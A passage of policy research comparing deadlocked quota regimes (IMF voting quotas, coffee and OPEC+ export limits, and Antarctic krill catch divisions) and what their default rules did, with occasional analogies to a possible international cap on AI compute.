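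*IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) sets out the terms on which Congress consented. The act moved $56.7 billion from the NAB to the quota, but only after the Treasury certified that it had taken all necessary steps to seek the end of the "systemic exemption". The Fund had introduced this rule in 2010 so that it could make a large loan to Greece despite doubts about whether Greece could repay its debts. The act also ended American participation in the NAB in 2022 unless Congress renewed it, and required the US director to consult Congress before approving large loans. The Fund abolished the exemption on 20 January 2016, six days before the amendment took effect. This was a fairly small concession, since IMF staff had already supported abolishing it.

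The delay is what one would expect from bargaining models in which the status quo persists until everyone with a veto agrees to change it. The United States held up the reforms although it was itself under-represented by GDP, and the members with the most to lose were European countries and Saudi Arabia. In January 2015 the members other than the United States that had yet to accept held only about 6 per cent of the votes, so most European governments must have agreed to a smaller share. The United States could block the amendment by doing nothing, whereas even a large European country would have had to organise a group of members to resist it openly.

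### How the Fund kept lending

The rollover kept the institution working. The Fund lent to Portugal, Greece, Ukraine and many others during the delay. No member left, and South Sudan joined in 2012. The Fund continued to vote on loans under the old shares, and nobody disputed that the votes were valid.

Quotas alone could not have paid for lending on this scale. In early 2015 they came to about $328 billion, just over a quarter of the Fund's resources. The NAB could supply about $510 billion, and 32 countries, not including the United States, had promised another $418 billion in separate bilateral loans. Both were meant to supplement the quotas temporarily. Lenders could approve use of the NAB for at most six months at a time, and bilateral loans could expire during a crisis.

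In 2012 China promised the Fund $43 billion in bilateral loans, and Brazil, India and Russia promised $10 billion each. They said they expected the 2010 reforms to take effect in good time. Lending brought no votes, so these countries were contributing more to the Fund while their shares stayed the same. The loans also weakened the argument for the reforms, because opponents in Washington could point out that the Fund had found enough money without the reforms. When a stopgap works well, members can more easily tolerate the existing quotas and so prolong them.

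The delay also held up the next review. As part of the 2010 agreement, the Governors had brought the fifteenth general review forward to January 2014 so that shares would move again soon after the first change. The Executive Board put off starting it to concentrate on the earlier reforms. The date moved to January 2015 and then to 15 December 2015, which was also the legal deadline under the Articles. After missing that deadline, the Governors passed a resolution to continue the review, as they had for three earlier late reviews, and set a target of late 2017, according to the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*. The duty to hold a review every five years has a deadline but no penalty, so it adds little to the rollover of existing quotas.

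### Looking for a way round the veto

By early 2015 the other members were looking for something they could do without Congress. The Executive Board proposed a resolution, described by the IMF (2015), under which the Governors would agree by 30 June on "interim steps" towards the aims of the 2010 reforms. It stressed that these were no substitute for the reforms themselves. The Governors adopted it in February. The main options were these:

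- **De-linking** would have let the quota increases go ahead without the amendment. Since members with 80 per cent of quotas had already consented, they could have paid and received their new votes at once.
- **Ad hoc increases** would have raised the quotas of only a few of the most under-represented members, as the Fund had done in 2008.

De-linking would have ended the American veto. If every other member had doubled its quota as planned and the United States had not, the US share would have fallen to roughly 10 per cent, well below the 15 per cent needed for a veto. De-linking also required American agreement, because it changed the terms of a decision on quotas, and the Congressional Research Service thought it extremely unlikely that any administration would agree.

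Ad hoc increases were more practical. An increase of less than 3 per cent in total quotas, all of it for China, would have given China its promised share. Total quotas could have grown by about 12 per cent before the American vote fell to 15 per cent. The administration would have had to vote for the increases, but Congress would not have had to pass a law, because the US quota would not have changed. But the increases would have reduced the share of every member that did not receive one. Governments that had accepted the 2010 package as a whole would have had to decide again who gained and who lost, without the larger increase that made the package easier to accept.

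The Executive Board did not reach agreement. In June it reported that it needed more time to build a consensus (IMF 2015), and it set new deadlines. If the United States had not ratified the reforms by 15 September, the directors would choose an interim solution by the end of that month and finish the work by mid-December. In September Rakesh Mohan, the director for India and three of its neighbours, saw more openness to ad hoc increases. His Brazilian colleague Otaviano Canuto also thought such increases were the probable outcome, but said that the Board had not yet discussed any interim steps. Congress approved the reforms in the week the Board's final deadline passed, so an interim solution was no longer needed.

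The interim steps may have put some pressure on Congress. Jacob Kirkegaard, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, read the directors' remarks in September as a signal that the world was ready to proceed without the United States. If so, it was partly a bluff, since the United States could block every option and the Fund's rules made no exception to that veto for long delays.

### Whether the delay produced rival lenders

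While the reforms were stalled, emerging economies founded their own lenders. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS) signed agreements for the New Development Bank and the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a $100 billion pool they could borrow from in a currency crisis. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had proposed, opened in January 2016, the month the IMF reforms took effect. The Bretton Woods Project wrote that the deadlock had "contributed" to such institutions, and that the BRICS had named their lack of representation as a reason for founding theirs. The BRICS also complained about the stalled reforms in their 2014 summit declaration.

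The delay was not the original cause of either the BRICS development bank or the East Asian currency pool. BRICS leaders were already discussing the bank in March 2012, seven months before the reforms were due. East Asian countries had built their currency pool even earlier, after their experience with the Fund in the crisis of 1997 and 1998. They enlarged it to $120 billion in March 2010, before the Fund's Governors had approved the reforms.

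The delay was also distinct from the larger problem of representation. If the reforms had been ratified promptly, China would have had 6.39 per cent of the quotas despite accounting for 12.7 per cent of the world economy, and the United States would have kept its veto. If the Chinese government wanted an institution in which it had the leading voice, prompt ratification would not have changed that. The two new banks also mostly finance infrastructure, which is the World Bank's business, and the World Bank divides its votes in a separate process.

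Of the three new lenders, only the BRICS reserve pool does the same job as the IMF, and it relies on the IMF, since a member without an IMF programme can borrow only 30 per cent of its limit. No member drew on the pool in its first ten years, so it took no business away from the IMF. The delay to the reforms probably made it easier for the BRICS to justify their institutions and perhaps led them to set them up slightly sooner, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The new lenders may also have helped to end the delay, because supporters of the reforms told Congress that it was better to give these countries a larger role in the IMF than to have them set up alternatives.

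### The reviews that followed

The fifteenth review closed in February 2020 without any increase. The first Trump administration considered the Fund's resources sufficient, and members doubled the NAB instead. In December 2023 the Governors completed the sixteenth review by approving a 50 per cent increase for every member, which would leave quota shares unchanged. The increase needs consent from members with 85 per cent of quotas, so the United States again has a veto. The first deadline was 15 November 2024. Two weeks earlier, 42 members with 36.65 per cent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF. A year later, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, and American consent alone would have raised the total above 90 per cent. The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority and has done so repeatedly, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the deadline to 15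 November 2026, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* records.

Congress left the increase out of its spending bill for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked again for fiscal 2027, according to Lawder of Reuters. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval in mid-October 2026. That month the IMF listed the US quota at SDR 82,994.2 million, the amount set by the 2010 reforms. Bilateral loans are again filling the gap. By October 2025, 36 lenders had extended their loans until the increase takes effect, but 29 of those extensions end no later than 31 December 2027.

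This second delay is harder to explain by a wish to protect the American share, because the increase would not change voting shares. The increase would also need no budget outlay, since it would largely transfer money from the NAB as before. Congress may have little reason to hurry while the Fund keeps lending. Approval would, however, clear the way for the seventeenth review, which is supposed to deal with quota shares. The Governors had asked for possible approaches to a new division by June 2025. In April 2026, the Executive Board produced eight general principles without any figures. The formula that guides quota shares still dates from 2008.

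### Votes and ceilings

States wanted larger IMF quotas, even though they would have to pay more, because quotas bring votes. The Fund counts the votes, so no member can take extra ones without permission. Even if China resented having only 4 per cent of the votes for five years, it could not cast 6 per cent. Members had no opportunity to cheat, so the rollover needed no inspectors.

A compute quota would cap something states do for themselves. A government that thought its old quota unfair could buy more chips or start a larger training run, and the other parties would have to find out and respond. It might also believe it had more to lose from five years of delay than a few percentage points of votes. The survival of the old quotas at the IMF is therefore weak evidence that old quotas would hold under a compute cap. The American delay applies more readily to compute, since a state with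 a veto and a tolerable old quota could let a revision wait for years without formally rejecting it.

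## Coffee and oil export quotas in deadlock

A country that exports coffee or oil, unlike an IMF member, can exceed its quota without anyone's permission. Commodity prices also react within days to an actual or expected change in supply, so the effect of a default rule shows up quickly. Coffee quotas lapsed in 1989. The large oil exporters let their limits lapse in March 2020, and in July 2021 they deadlocked again with limits still in force.

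### How the coffee quotas worked

Coffee exporters and importers negotiated the first International Coffee Agreement in 1962 to keep prices up by holding back supply. The agreement created the International Coffee Organization in London, which came into existence provisionally in July 1963, almost six months before enough states had ratified the agreement (International Coffee Organization, 2013). Further agreements followed in 1968, 1976 and 1983, each for a fixed term (Foli, 2015, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*).

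Each year the organisation's council set a total for exports and divided it among the exporting members. An annex to the *International Coffee Agreement 1983* listed their shares. Brazil's was the largest, at about 30 per cent. The council aimed to keep the price between $1.20 and $1.40 a pound, so it cut the total when the price fell below that range and raised it when the price rose above it. If the price rose far enough, the quotas stopped applying. The importing members did most of the enforcement. Their customs officers turned away coffee from a member country if it lacked the stamps showing that it was within quota.

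The quotas covered only exports to importing members, as Coggins explains. Exporters could sell as much as they liked to the Soviet Union and other countries outside the agreement, and often charged them far less than members paid. Consumers in the United States and western Europe therefore paid more than outsiders for the same coffee, and some of the cheap coffee reached their markets with false papers.

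### The suspension of July 1989

The 1983 agreement was due to expire on 30 September 1989, and its quotas would lapse by default if members agreed on nothing new. The United States wanted to end the discounts for non-members and enlarge the quotas for the mild arabica coffees of Central America and Mexico, which American roasters increasingly preferred. Larger quotas for these coffees meant smaller shares for other exporters, and Brazil refused to give up any of its own share. A decision on quotas needed two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes, so either group could block it.

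In early July the council gave up. It extended the agreement for two years without quotas and suspended the existing quotas from 4 July, almost three months before they would have run out. Exporters who expected no limits in October had little reason to hold coffee back over the summer, since it would probably fetch less later. A news report of 4 July by Neagle (1989) already had the words "Prices Plummet" in its headline. By October the price was about half what it had been at the start of the year. These are yearly averages of the organisation's composite price, which combines the main types of coffee:

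| Year | US cents per pound |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 116 |
| 1989 | 92 |
| 1990 | 72 |
| 1991 | 67 |
| 1992 | 53 |
| 1993 | 62 |
| 1994 | 134 |

Exporters shipped more coffee after the quotas ended but earned less from it. Foli writes that the 1992 price was the lowest in twenty years.

The lapse set off the fall in price, but the quotas had contributed to it. High prices had encouraged farmers to plant more trees, and the export limits had left producing countries with large stocks, which they sold once the limits ended. The quotas had also stopped applying in February 1986, after a drought in Brazil, but the price averaged 171 cents that year because coffee was scarce. So the end of a quota lowers the price only if the quota was holding back a surplus. The price recovered in 1994 because of frosts in Brazil, not because of the agreement.

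### An organisation without quotas

The organisation survived. Its members continued to report their exports and stocks, and it continued to publish prices. This combination, in which limits end but data exchange continues, proved easy to sustain because traders and governments on both sides wanted the figures. *Information central* (Harris, 2011) describes an organisation that had come to pride itself on helping the industry, after years in which traders and roasters had blamed its rules for holding them back.

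Even with the data, talks on restoring the quotas failed in 1993, and the *International Coffee Agreement 1994* contained none. The exporters formed a new association to withhold coffee by themselves, but they could not enforce the limits without importers turning away the excess, and the association closed in 2002. When the United States announced its withdrawal in 2018, Daily Coffee News' *The United States Is Withdrawing from the International Coffee Agreement* (2018) noted that the agreement had had no "regulatory teeth" on quotas since the failed negotiations of 1989.

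Coffee quotas had earlier ended in 1972, when exporters and importers could not agree on how to adjust prices for the falling dollar. The 1976 agreement provided for their return if prices fell far enough, which happened in 1980. No such trigger existed after 1989. By the early 1990s the United States was also less interested in supporting higher coffee prices, which it had done during the Cold War partly to keep Latin American governments stable and friendly. Importers could buy cheap coffee for as long as the deadlock lasted, and any new quota needed their votes.

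### March 2020: the oil limits lapse

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has coordinated oil output with Russia and several other producers since the end of 2016, in a wider group known as OPEC+. Members adopt each new set of limits by unanimous decision at meetings of ministers, without signing a treaty, and nobody can take a member to court for exceeding its limit.

In early 2020 the limits kept 1.7 million barrels a day off the market, and Saudi Arabia was voluntarily withholding another 400,000, according to The Moscow Times. The limits were due to expire on 31 March. In Vienna on 6 March, OPEC asked Russia to join in cutting a further 1.5 million barrels a day until the end of the year, because the coronavirus was reducing demand. Russia refused, but was willing to extend the existing cuts for a few months. OPEC could have accepted that short rollover, but instead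 removed all limits on its own production, as El Gamal, Lawler and Astakhova (2020) report in *OPEC's pact with Russia falls apart, sending oil into tailspin*.

The limits had more than three weeks left to run, but several members ignored them. S&P Global's *Gulf OPEC states get head start in market share war* (2020) estimated that OPEC's output rose by 980,000 barrels a day in March, to 28.97 million, and that compliance with the cuts fell to 13 per cent. Saudi Arabia raised its output from 9.69 million barrels a day in February to 10.15 million in March. For April it promised to supply 12.3 million, and Russia said it would add 500,000.

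Brent, the main international oil price, fell 10 per cent on the day of the meeting. Saudi Arabia cut its selling prices over the weekend, and Brent fell by about a quarter on the next trading day. Brent fell from $51.90 a barrel on 2 March to $24.90 on 18 March, according to *Oil Supply Shock in the time of the Coronavirus* (2020), a paper from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Attempts to mediate between Saudi Arabia and Russia had made no progress by 16 March, according to Hart Energy. In a statement to the IMF in April, OPEC said oil had lost about two thirds of its value over the quarter.

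The producers held an emergency meeting on 9 April and completed a new deal on 12 April, 37 days after the talks had failed. President Trump had pressed both Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle, since low prices were ruining American oil companies. The deal, quoted in Edmonton's Business' *OPEC agrees to scale down crude oil production* (2020), cut output in steps from a baseline, the level of production from which the group calculates each member's cut:

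- 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June 2020
- 7.7 million for the rest of 2020
- 5.8 million from January 2021 to 30 April 2022

Most members' baseline was their October 2018 output, but Saudi Arabia and Russia each had a baseline of 11 million barrels a day. April was the only month in which the group had no limits.

### How much of the crash was due to the lapse

The pandemic caused most of the fall in price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments, estimated that world demand in April was 29 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia and Russia had announced about 3 million barrels a day of extra oil for that month, roughly a tenth of the drop in demand. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2020) calculated that the May cut would in practice be 10.7 million barrels a day rather than 9.7 million, because April output had been so high.

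*Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a World Bank statistical study by Wheeler, Baffes and colleagues, found that demand was the predominant cause of the price collapse. *Pandemics and Oil Shocks*, another statistical study, separated a pandemic shock from ordinary changes in supply, demand and financial markets. It similarly found no evidence of a strong effect from the price war between Russia and Saudi Arabia. The Oxford paper attributes the collapse to both the pandemic and the end of the agreement.

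The lapse probably accounts for a good part of the sharp price falls on 6 and 9 March, which came directly after the breakdown of the Vienna talks and the Saudi response. When the talks failed, OPEC still expected world demand to grow slightly in 2020, by 480,000 barrels a day, as S&P Global reported that evening, and traders did not yet know how many countries would shut down. By April, however, a rollover of the old cuts would have made little difference to the price, and even the deeper cut that Russia had rejected would have been far too small.

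### July 2021: the limits continue

By the summer of 2021 demand was recovering, and the group was letting members produce more each month. Saudi Arabia and Russia proposed raising output by another 400,000 barrels a day each month from August to December. They also wanted to extend the agreement from April to December 2022, according to CSIS's *OPEC Deadlock Leaves Market Guessing* (2021).

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the increases but would agree to the extension only if the group first raised the UAE's baseline. The baseline was still 3.168 million barrels a day, although the UAE said it could now produce close to 4 million. Gupta (2021) reported for S&P Global that the UAE said 35 per cent of its capacity was shut, compared with an average of 22 per cent for other members.

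The dispute emerged on 1 July, and the group called off its meeting on 5 July. This time the earlier agreement still had nine months to run, so quotas would stay at their July level unless the ministers agreed on an increase. One delegate told Wang (2021), also of S&P Global, that August production should "technically" be a rollover.

Oil prices rose instead of crashing, because frozen quotas left too little oil for a growing market. Brent reached $77.16 on 5 July, its highest since October 2018, and eased to about $75 over the following week. Analysts still worried that members would stop complying with their quotas. Stephen Brennock of the brokerage PVM told Wang that the risk grew with every day without a deal.

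In July, the 19 countries with quotas produced 35.99 million barrels a day, slightly less than the 36.34 million they were allowed, according to S&P Global. OPEC's own compliance figure was 110 per cent (The News, *20th OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting concludes*, 2021), which means that members had cut more than they had promised. The UAE raised its output by 40,000 barrels a day, exactly in line with its new quota, according to a survey by Lawler (2021). Some of this compliance was involuntary, since only eight of the 22 producers in the S&P Global survey managed to increase output at all. Russia produced more than its quota.

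The ministers settled on 18 July, after 17 days. They adopted the monthly increases, extended the agreement to the end of 2022 and raised five baselines from May 2022. Argus Media's *Opec+ strikes deal to raise output from August* (2021) gives the figures:

| Member | Old baseline (million barrels a day) | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Russia | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Iraq | 4.652 | 4.803 |
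| UAE | 3.168 | 3.5 |
| Kuwait | 2.809 | 2.959 |

The UAE got less than half of what it wanted, and the other four got something in return for agreeing. Russia's increase was mostly nominal, because it had never produced anywhere near its old baseline. None of the five had to accept a lower baseline, though countries left out of the increase ended up with a slightly smaller share of the total.

The deal came before August, so the default mattered only as a prospect and never held down output in a month for which the group had planned an increase. The default was a nine-month rollover of the quotas followed by a lapse. The rollover would have hurt the UAE more than most members, since it had so much idle capacity. The UAE's bargaining power came from the lapse, because once the limits ended in April 2022 it could have pumped freely unless it agreed to an extension.

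### Comparing the two oil deadlocks

The group was nearly the same in both years, with 23 members who each had a veto. In 2020 several members began exceeding their quotas while these were still in force, because everybody knew they would end within weeks. In 2021 the members had quotas for the following month whatever happened, and they mostly kept to them. This suggests that an approaching lapse can weaken limits before they expire. The coffee exporters similarly dropped their quotas in July rather than waiting for September.

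The comparison cannot prove that the default made the difference. Demand was collapsing in 2020, when members were arguing over further cuts that would hurt them all, and rising in 2021, when they were arguing over how to share an increase. Saudi Arabia also chose the price war to punish Russia, and it might have raised output even if a clause had kept the old limits in force. Two events in one cartel are too few to separate these causes. The 2021 deadlock also lasted only 17 days. If the quotas had stayed frozen into the autumn while prices climbed, members with idle wells would have been strongly tempted to cheat.

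### Why the oil producers could start again

A producer can turn down its wells within days or weeks, so the members could reverse the surge of April 2020 almost as soon as they agreed to. The IEA expected world supply to fall by 12 million barrels a day in May, with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE cutting from record highs. The surplus oil went into storage tanks, and the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2021) found that refiners had worked off the previous year's excess stocks by July 2021. An AI model trained during a lapse, by contrast, would remain after the lapse ended.

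Every member of OPEC+ sells oil, and each could see its income falling daily. None could expect to gain by waiting, especially as the world was running out of oil storage. Coffee exporters could also have cut their shipments again, and the organisation's price data showed them what they were losing. But the coffee agreement included the buying countries, which gained from low prices and held half the votes.

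Restoring the oil limits did not undo all the damage. On 20 April 2020, eight days after the deal, the main American oil price briefly fell below zero because traders had nowhere to put the oil they were due to receive. Several American producers went bankrupt that year.

### New baselines and departures since 2021

The 2021 settlement kept the UAE in the group for less than five years. The group raised the UAE's baseline several more times, but the country's capacity grew faster, to 4.85 million barrels a day in 2026 by its own count, according to Argus Media's *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path*. On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced it would leave on 1 May, as Michigan Public reported. bne IntelliNews' *UAE withdraws from OPEC following years of frustration* traces the break to the 2021 baseline dispute. Angola had left at the start of 2024 after rejecting a lower quota. A member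 that dislikes its share under a rollover can leave OPEC+ at a few days' notice, whereas Japan had to wait two years to leave the Washington Naval Treaty.

The group has meanwhile tried to take baselines out of the bargaining. For 2027 it asked outside consultants, in most cases the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton, to assess how much each member can produce, and it planned to base quotas on the results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) reports that some of the 21 remaining members were contesting their figures before ministers met on 29 November. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq rejected an estimate of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. Kazakhstan also disputes its figure. An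 expert assessment gives members a common figure to discuss, but each member can still delay the result as long as all must approve it.

The meeting postponed the decision until 6 June 2027. Delegates said the existing targets would continue for the first quarter, and on 6 December Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said they would continue into the following year (Sputnik, *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year*, 2026). But the group's statement neither set new targets nor explicitly extended the old ones (Johnston, *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, 2026).

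The ambiguity has little practical effect for now. The war with Iran has disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and the group will enter 2027 producing over two million barrels a day less than its quotas allow, according to an analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). The old quotas will constrain production again only when Gulf producers can export freely, and Iraq will then have more to gain from exceeding its quota.

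## Antarctic krill, where the total limit stayed and its division lapsed

Unlike the coffee quotas of 1989 and the oil limits of March 2020, which lapsed entirely, the Antarctic krill regime lapsed only in part. Governments still limit the total catch, but since late 2024 they have had no rule dividing it among fishing grounds. Krill are shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat and that companies turn into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements.

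### A permanent total and a temporary division

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has set fishing rules for the Southern Ocean since 1982. Its 27 members, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, meet every October in Hobart, Australia. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) limits krill catches in the south-west Atlantic, where almost all krill fishing takes place, to 5.61 million tonnes a season. A lower limit of 620,000 tonnes, called the trigger level, applies until members divide the higher limit among small management units. Because the measure has no end date, the trigger level stays in force during a deadlock, and members who want to catch more need everyone's agreement.

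The trigger level of 620,000 tonnes is rather arbitrary. The commission calculated it in 1991 by adding up the largest catch on record from each part of the region. It has since raised the higher ceiling from 1.5 million tonnes to 5.61 million as its estimates of the stock changed, but it has never changed the trigger level. A survey in 2000 put the region's krill at 56 million tonnes, so the trigger level is only about 1 per cent of the stock.

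A fleet could still do harm by taking the whole amount from one place. Penguins and seals that breed on land must feed near their colonies, and CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2021) gives their protection as a reason for spreading the catch. This second measure, dating from 2009, allowed no more than 25 per cent of the trigger level to come from around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45 per cent each from the South Orkney Islands and South Georgia, and 15 per cent from the South Sandwich Islands. The percentages add up to 130 to give ships some choice about where to fish.

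Unlike the total, the division had an end date. It was due to expire in 2021, but the members extended it by one year in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

### How the division lapsed

In 2024 the members tried to replace the yearly extensions with a package that combined larger catches around the Peninsula with a marine protected area that Argentina and Chile had been proposing for years. They discussed it at a symposium in South Korea in July and again in Hobart in October. Most members were willing to extend the division for one more year and then try the new system for three. China argued that larger catches could be allowed without waiting for the protected area. Russia rejected the link between the two and disputed the science behind both.

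After the package failed, the chair proposed rolling over the division for the 2024/25 season. Most members agreed, but CCAMLR's preliminary report on the meeting records that there was no consensus, and the division expired when the 2023/24 season ended on 30 November 2024.

The report does not name any country that refused. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, was told that China had refused, while The Maritime Executive's *China and Russia threaten a fundamental principle of the Antarctic Treaty* blames both China and Russia. A year later, the American and Australian delegates each blamed "one Member".

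China replied that no delegation had asked for the division to expire, and that it had expired under its own terms. This is literally true, but the end date let a single member end the division by refusing to extend it, without the unanimous agreement needed to abolish a permanent one.

China also had an argument on the merits. In 2022 the commission's scientists advised that the Peninsula area alone could support a catch of 668,101 tonnes, more than the trigger level for the whole region, although other members pointed out that this advice assumed the catch would be spread out. China said in 2025 that, after three extensions, a fourth would have been a "pointless delay" that made members less eager to adopt something better. The same objection applies to any rollover, and the commission has now met twice without agreeing to one.

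### The 2024/25 season

The first season without a division began on 1 December 2024. These catches, in tonnes, are from CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026):

| Area | Former limit | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 153,587 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 184,836 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 85,780 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
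| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole region | 620,000 | 424,203 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The Peninsula limit had clearly restricted the catch there. In each of the twelve seasons before it lapsed, ships took between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes in the area. The other limits had rarely restricted catches, and even in 2024/25 the South Orkneys catch would have been within the old limit.

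In 2024 the fleet used up its allowance at the Peninsula in May and moved to South Georgia for the winter. In 2025 it passed the old limit in May but stayed, and caught another 176,000 tonnes at the Peninsula in June and July. Over the 2025 season Norwegian ships caught 171,003 tonnes there and Chinese ships 160,344, so each country alone caught more than the old rule had allowed all countries combined.

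The commission's scientific committee concluded that catches this high at the Peninsula could not have occurred under the old division, though sea ice and krill movements may also have affected where ships fished. Most members said the situation was no longer precautionary. China answered that there was no evidence of damage and that fleets naturally gather where the fish are. The commission doesn't yet have the monitoring to determine whether the concentrated fishing did any harm.

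Voluntary restraint did not replace the lapsed rule. According to CCAMLR's report on its 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the krill companies' association had promised to keep spreading the catch as before and had not done so. Chile said its fleet left the Peninsula once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. The fishery data are consistent with this, since Chilean ships took the season's entire catch at South Georgia. But Chile accounted for only 3 per cent of the regional total, and its restraint left more krill at the Peninsula for other fleets.

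The fleet reached the trigger level at the end of July. The fishery closed on 1 August, four months before the end of the season and for the first time in its history.

### Did the fleets race?

An undivided total gives each party a reason to race, as in the example of A, B and C, but the krill figures fit this only partly. The fleet had caught 357,000 tonnes by the end of April 2025, up from 284,000 a year earlier, with the same number of ships. The old limit at the Peninsula would not have stopped anyone by then, so the lapse cannot have directly caused this early increase. Captains may have hurried because they expected the total to run out, or the fishing may have been good.

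In the next season, the fleet reached 620,000 tonnes on 12 August 2026, eleven days later than the year before, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026). The later date doesn't suggest that a race was speeding up.

The clearer effect is on who gets the krill. De Augustinis (2026), in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, reports that Norway's only krill operator took 63 per cent of the catch in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. Norway's catch therefore rose by only about 12,000 tonnes, while other countries took the rest of the 127,000-tonne regional increase. Norway and China are adding ships. Now that the fleet reaches the ceiling every year, a new ship mostly catches krill that existing ships would have caught, and it brings the closing date forward. Companies would be better off with fewer ships and a longer season, but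 no country can count on the others to hold back.

### Why the ceiling held

The fleet exceeded the trigger level by 4,917 tonnes, less than 1 per cent. It was catching about 3,300 tonnes a day in July, so the excess amounts to a day and a half of fishing.

The commission's secretariat in Hobart kept the excess this low through frequent catch reports. Countries must report their ships' catches for every five-day period within two days of its end. The secretariat adds up the reports, estimates when the total will reach the limit and announces a closing date. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 31-02* (2007), ships must have their nets out of the water by the stated hour and should leave the area. If a ship is late, the country whose flag it flies must investigate and report to the commission. Members do not vote on the closure, so they cannot block it even when they are deadlocked on other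 matters.

Enforcement is light. The figures come from the ships themselves, and the measure sets no international penalty for a late ship, only an inquiry by its own government. Krill ships carry scientific observers, but in 2025 the EU was still calling for stricter observer rules, near-real-time position data for the secretariat, and inspections of every krill landing. The system probably works because there are so few ships to watch. Only twelve fished in 2024/25, and each country had to tell the commission in advance which ones it would send.

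Nobody disputed the total limit, which also helped. China rejected the old division as outdated but defended the total as sufficient protection by itself, and Russia took much the same view. The governments that wanted larger catches were trying to have the limit changed, and openly exceeding it would have damaged their case.

The same commission also manages a fishery with no permanent limit, for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia. Its members have to adopt a new measure each time the old one expires, and Russia has refused to agree to one since 2021. Ships continued to fish there from 2022 to 2024 with no measure in force, and the members disagreed about whether this was legal. Britain, which governs the islands, defended the fishing as sustainable and accused Russia of blocking the limit for political reasons. In the krill fishery, by contrast, it was clear to everyone on 1 August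 2025 that fishing had to stop.

### Two more failed meetings

In October 2025 several members asked to restore the old division for one season while talks continued. Britain offered two other ways of spreading the catch. Norway also wanted to spread it, but as part of a plan that would have raised the total limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Chile and Australia refused any increase without a protected area or similar safeguards, and China said returning to the old division was not an option. A last American draft, which would only have recorded the points everyone seemed to accept, also failed.

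The lapse changed what each side had to bargain for. Until 2024 the division was in place, and governments that wanted more krill had to offer something in return for a higher total. By 2025 those that wanted to protect the Peninsula had to bargain for a rule they used to have. New Zealand complained that one member would accept a division only with a substantial increase in catches. The permanent total limited the damage. Australia, though bitterly disappointed about the division, took comfort that the commission had kept the trigger level and refused to raise it.

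Each side held something the other wanted, and both could tolerate the default. The fishing countries could work the best grounds without restriction, though their ships stood idle after the early closure. The other members could be sure that the catch would not grow much beyond 620,000 tonnes. An American delegate said that nobody liked the status quo but that the members had not been able to compromise enough to change it. This is some evidence against the idea that a deadlock lasts because the default suits one party, since here it seems to have lasted because neither side found the default intolerable.

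Before the 2026 meeting, China and Norway were promoting a system that combined larger catches with the protected area. Matts Johansen, head of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, told De Augustinis in April that he hoped the necessary decisions would be made in October. Heilprin's *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (2026), drawing on a conservation campaign's account, reported that the talks ended on 30 October with neither new krill rules nor a protected area. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) was more hopeful and described momentum for breaking the deadlock in 2027. On 1 December 2026, a third season began with a total catch limit but no division of it.

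### A tuna commission that avoided a lapse

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific and also works by consensus, nearly lost its main rules when they were due to expire on 31 December 2020. Those rules made large net-fishing ships stop for 72 days a year and limited how much bigeye tuna the main longline fleets could catch. The members failed to agree on an extension at their annual meeting in early December, but held an emergency meeting on 22 December and extended the rules through 2021. The following October they agreed on new rules for three years. They may have returned so quickly because they had no permanent total limit and would have started the new year with neither the closures nor the catch limits. Members of the krill commission knew in 2024 that the worst outcome was a catch of 620,000 tonnes taken from the wrong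 place. If that is right, a permanent total limits the damage from a lapse but also reduces the pressure to repair it. However, the tuna members were also deciding on a plain extension, and the krill members had agreed to three of those before the fourth failed.

### Areas rather than countries

The krill division limited catches by area and never gave any country a share. Ships from different countries were already competing for the same 155,000 tonnes at the Peninsula before 2024, so the lapse removed only a rule about where to fish. If national shares had expired under a permanent total, governments would have lost something they regarded as their own, and they might have competed harder for the catch or begun to challenge the total too. The fishery is also unusually easy to supervise. Five countries fished in 2024/25, with Norway and China taking 89 per cent of the catch, and the secretariat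 can follow the twelve ships through five-day reports. A cap on computing power would be much harder to supervise because the total would be spread over many owners and sites.

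## How the default changes the bargaining

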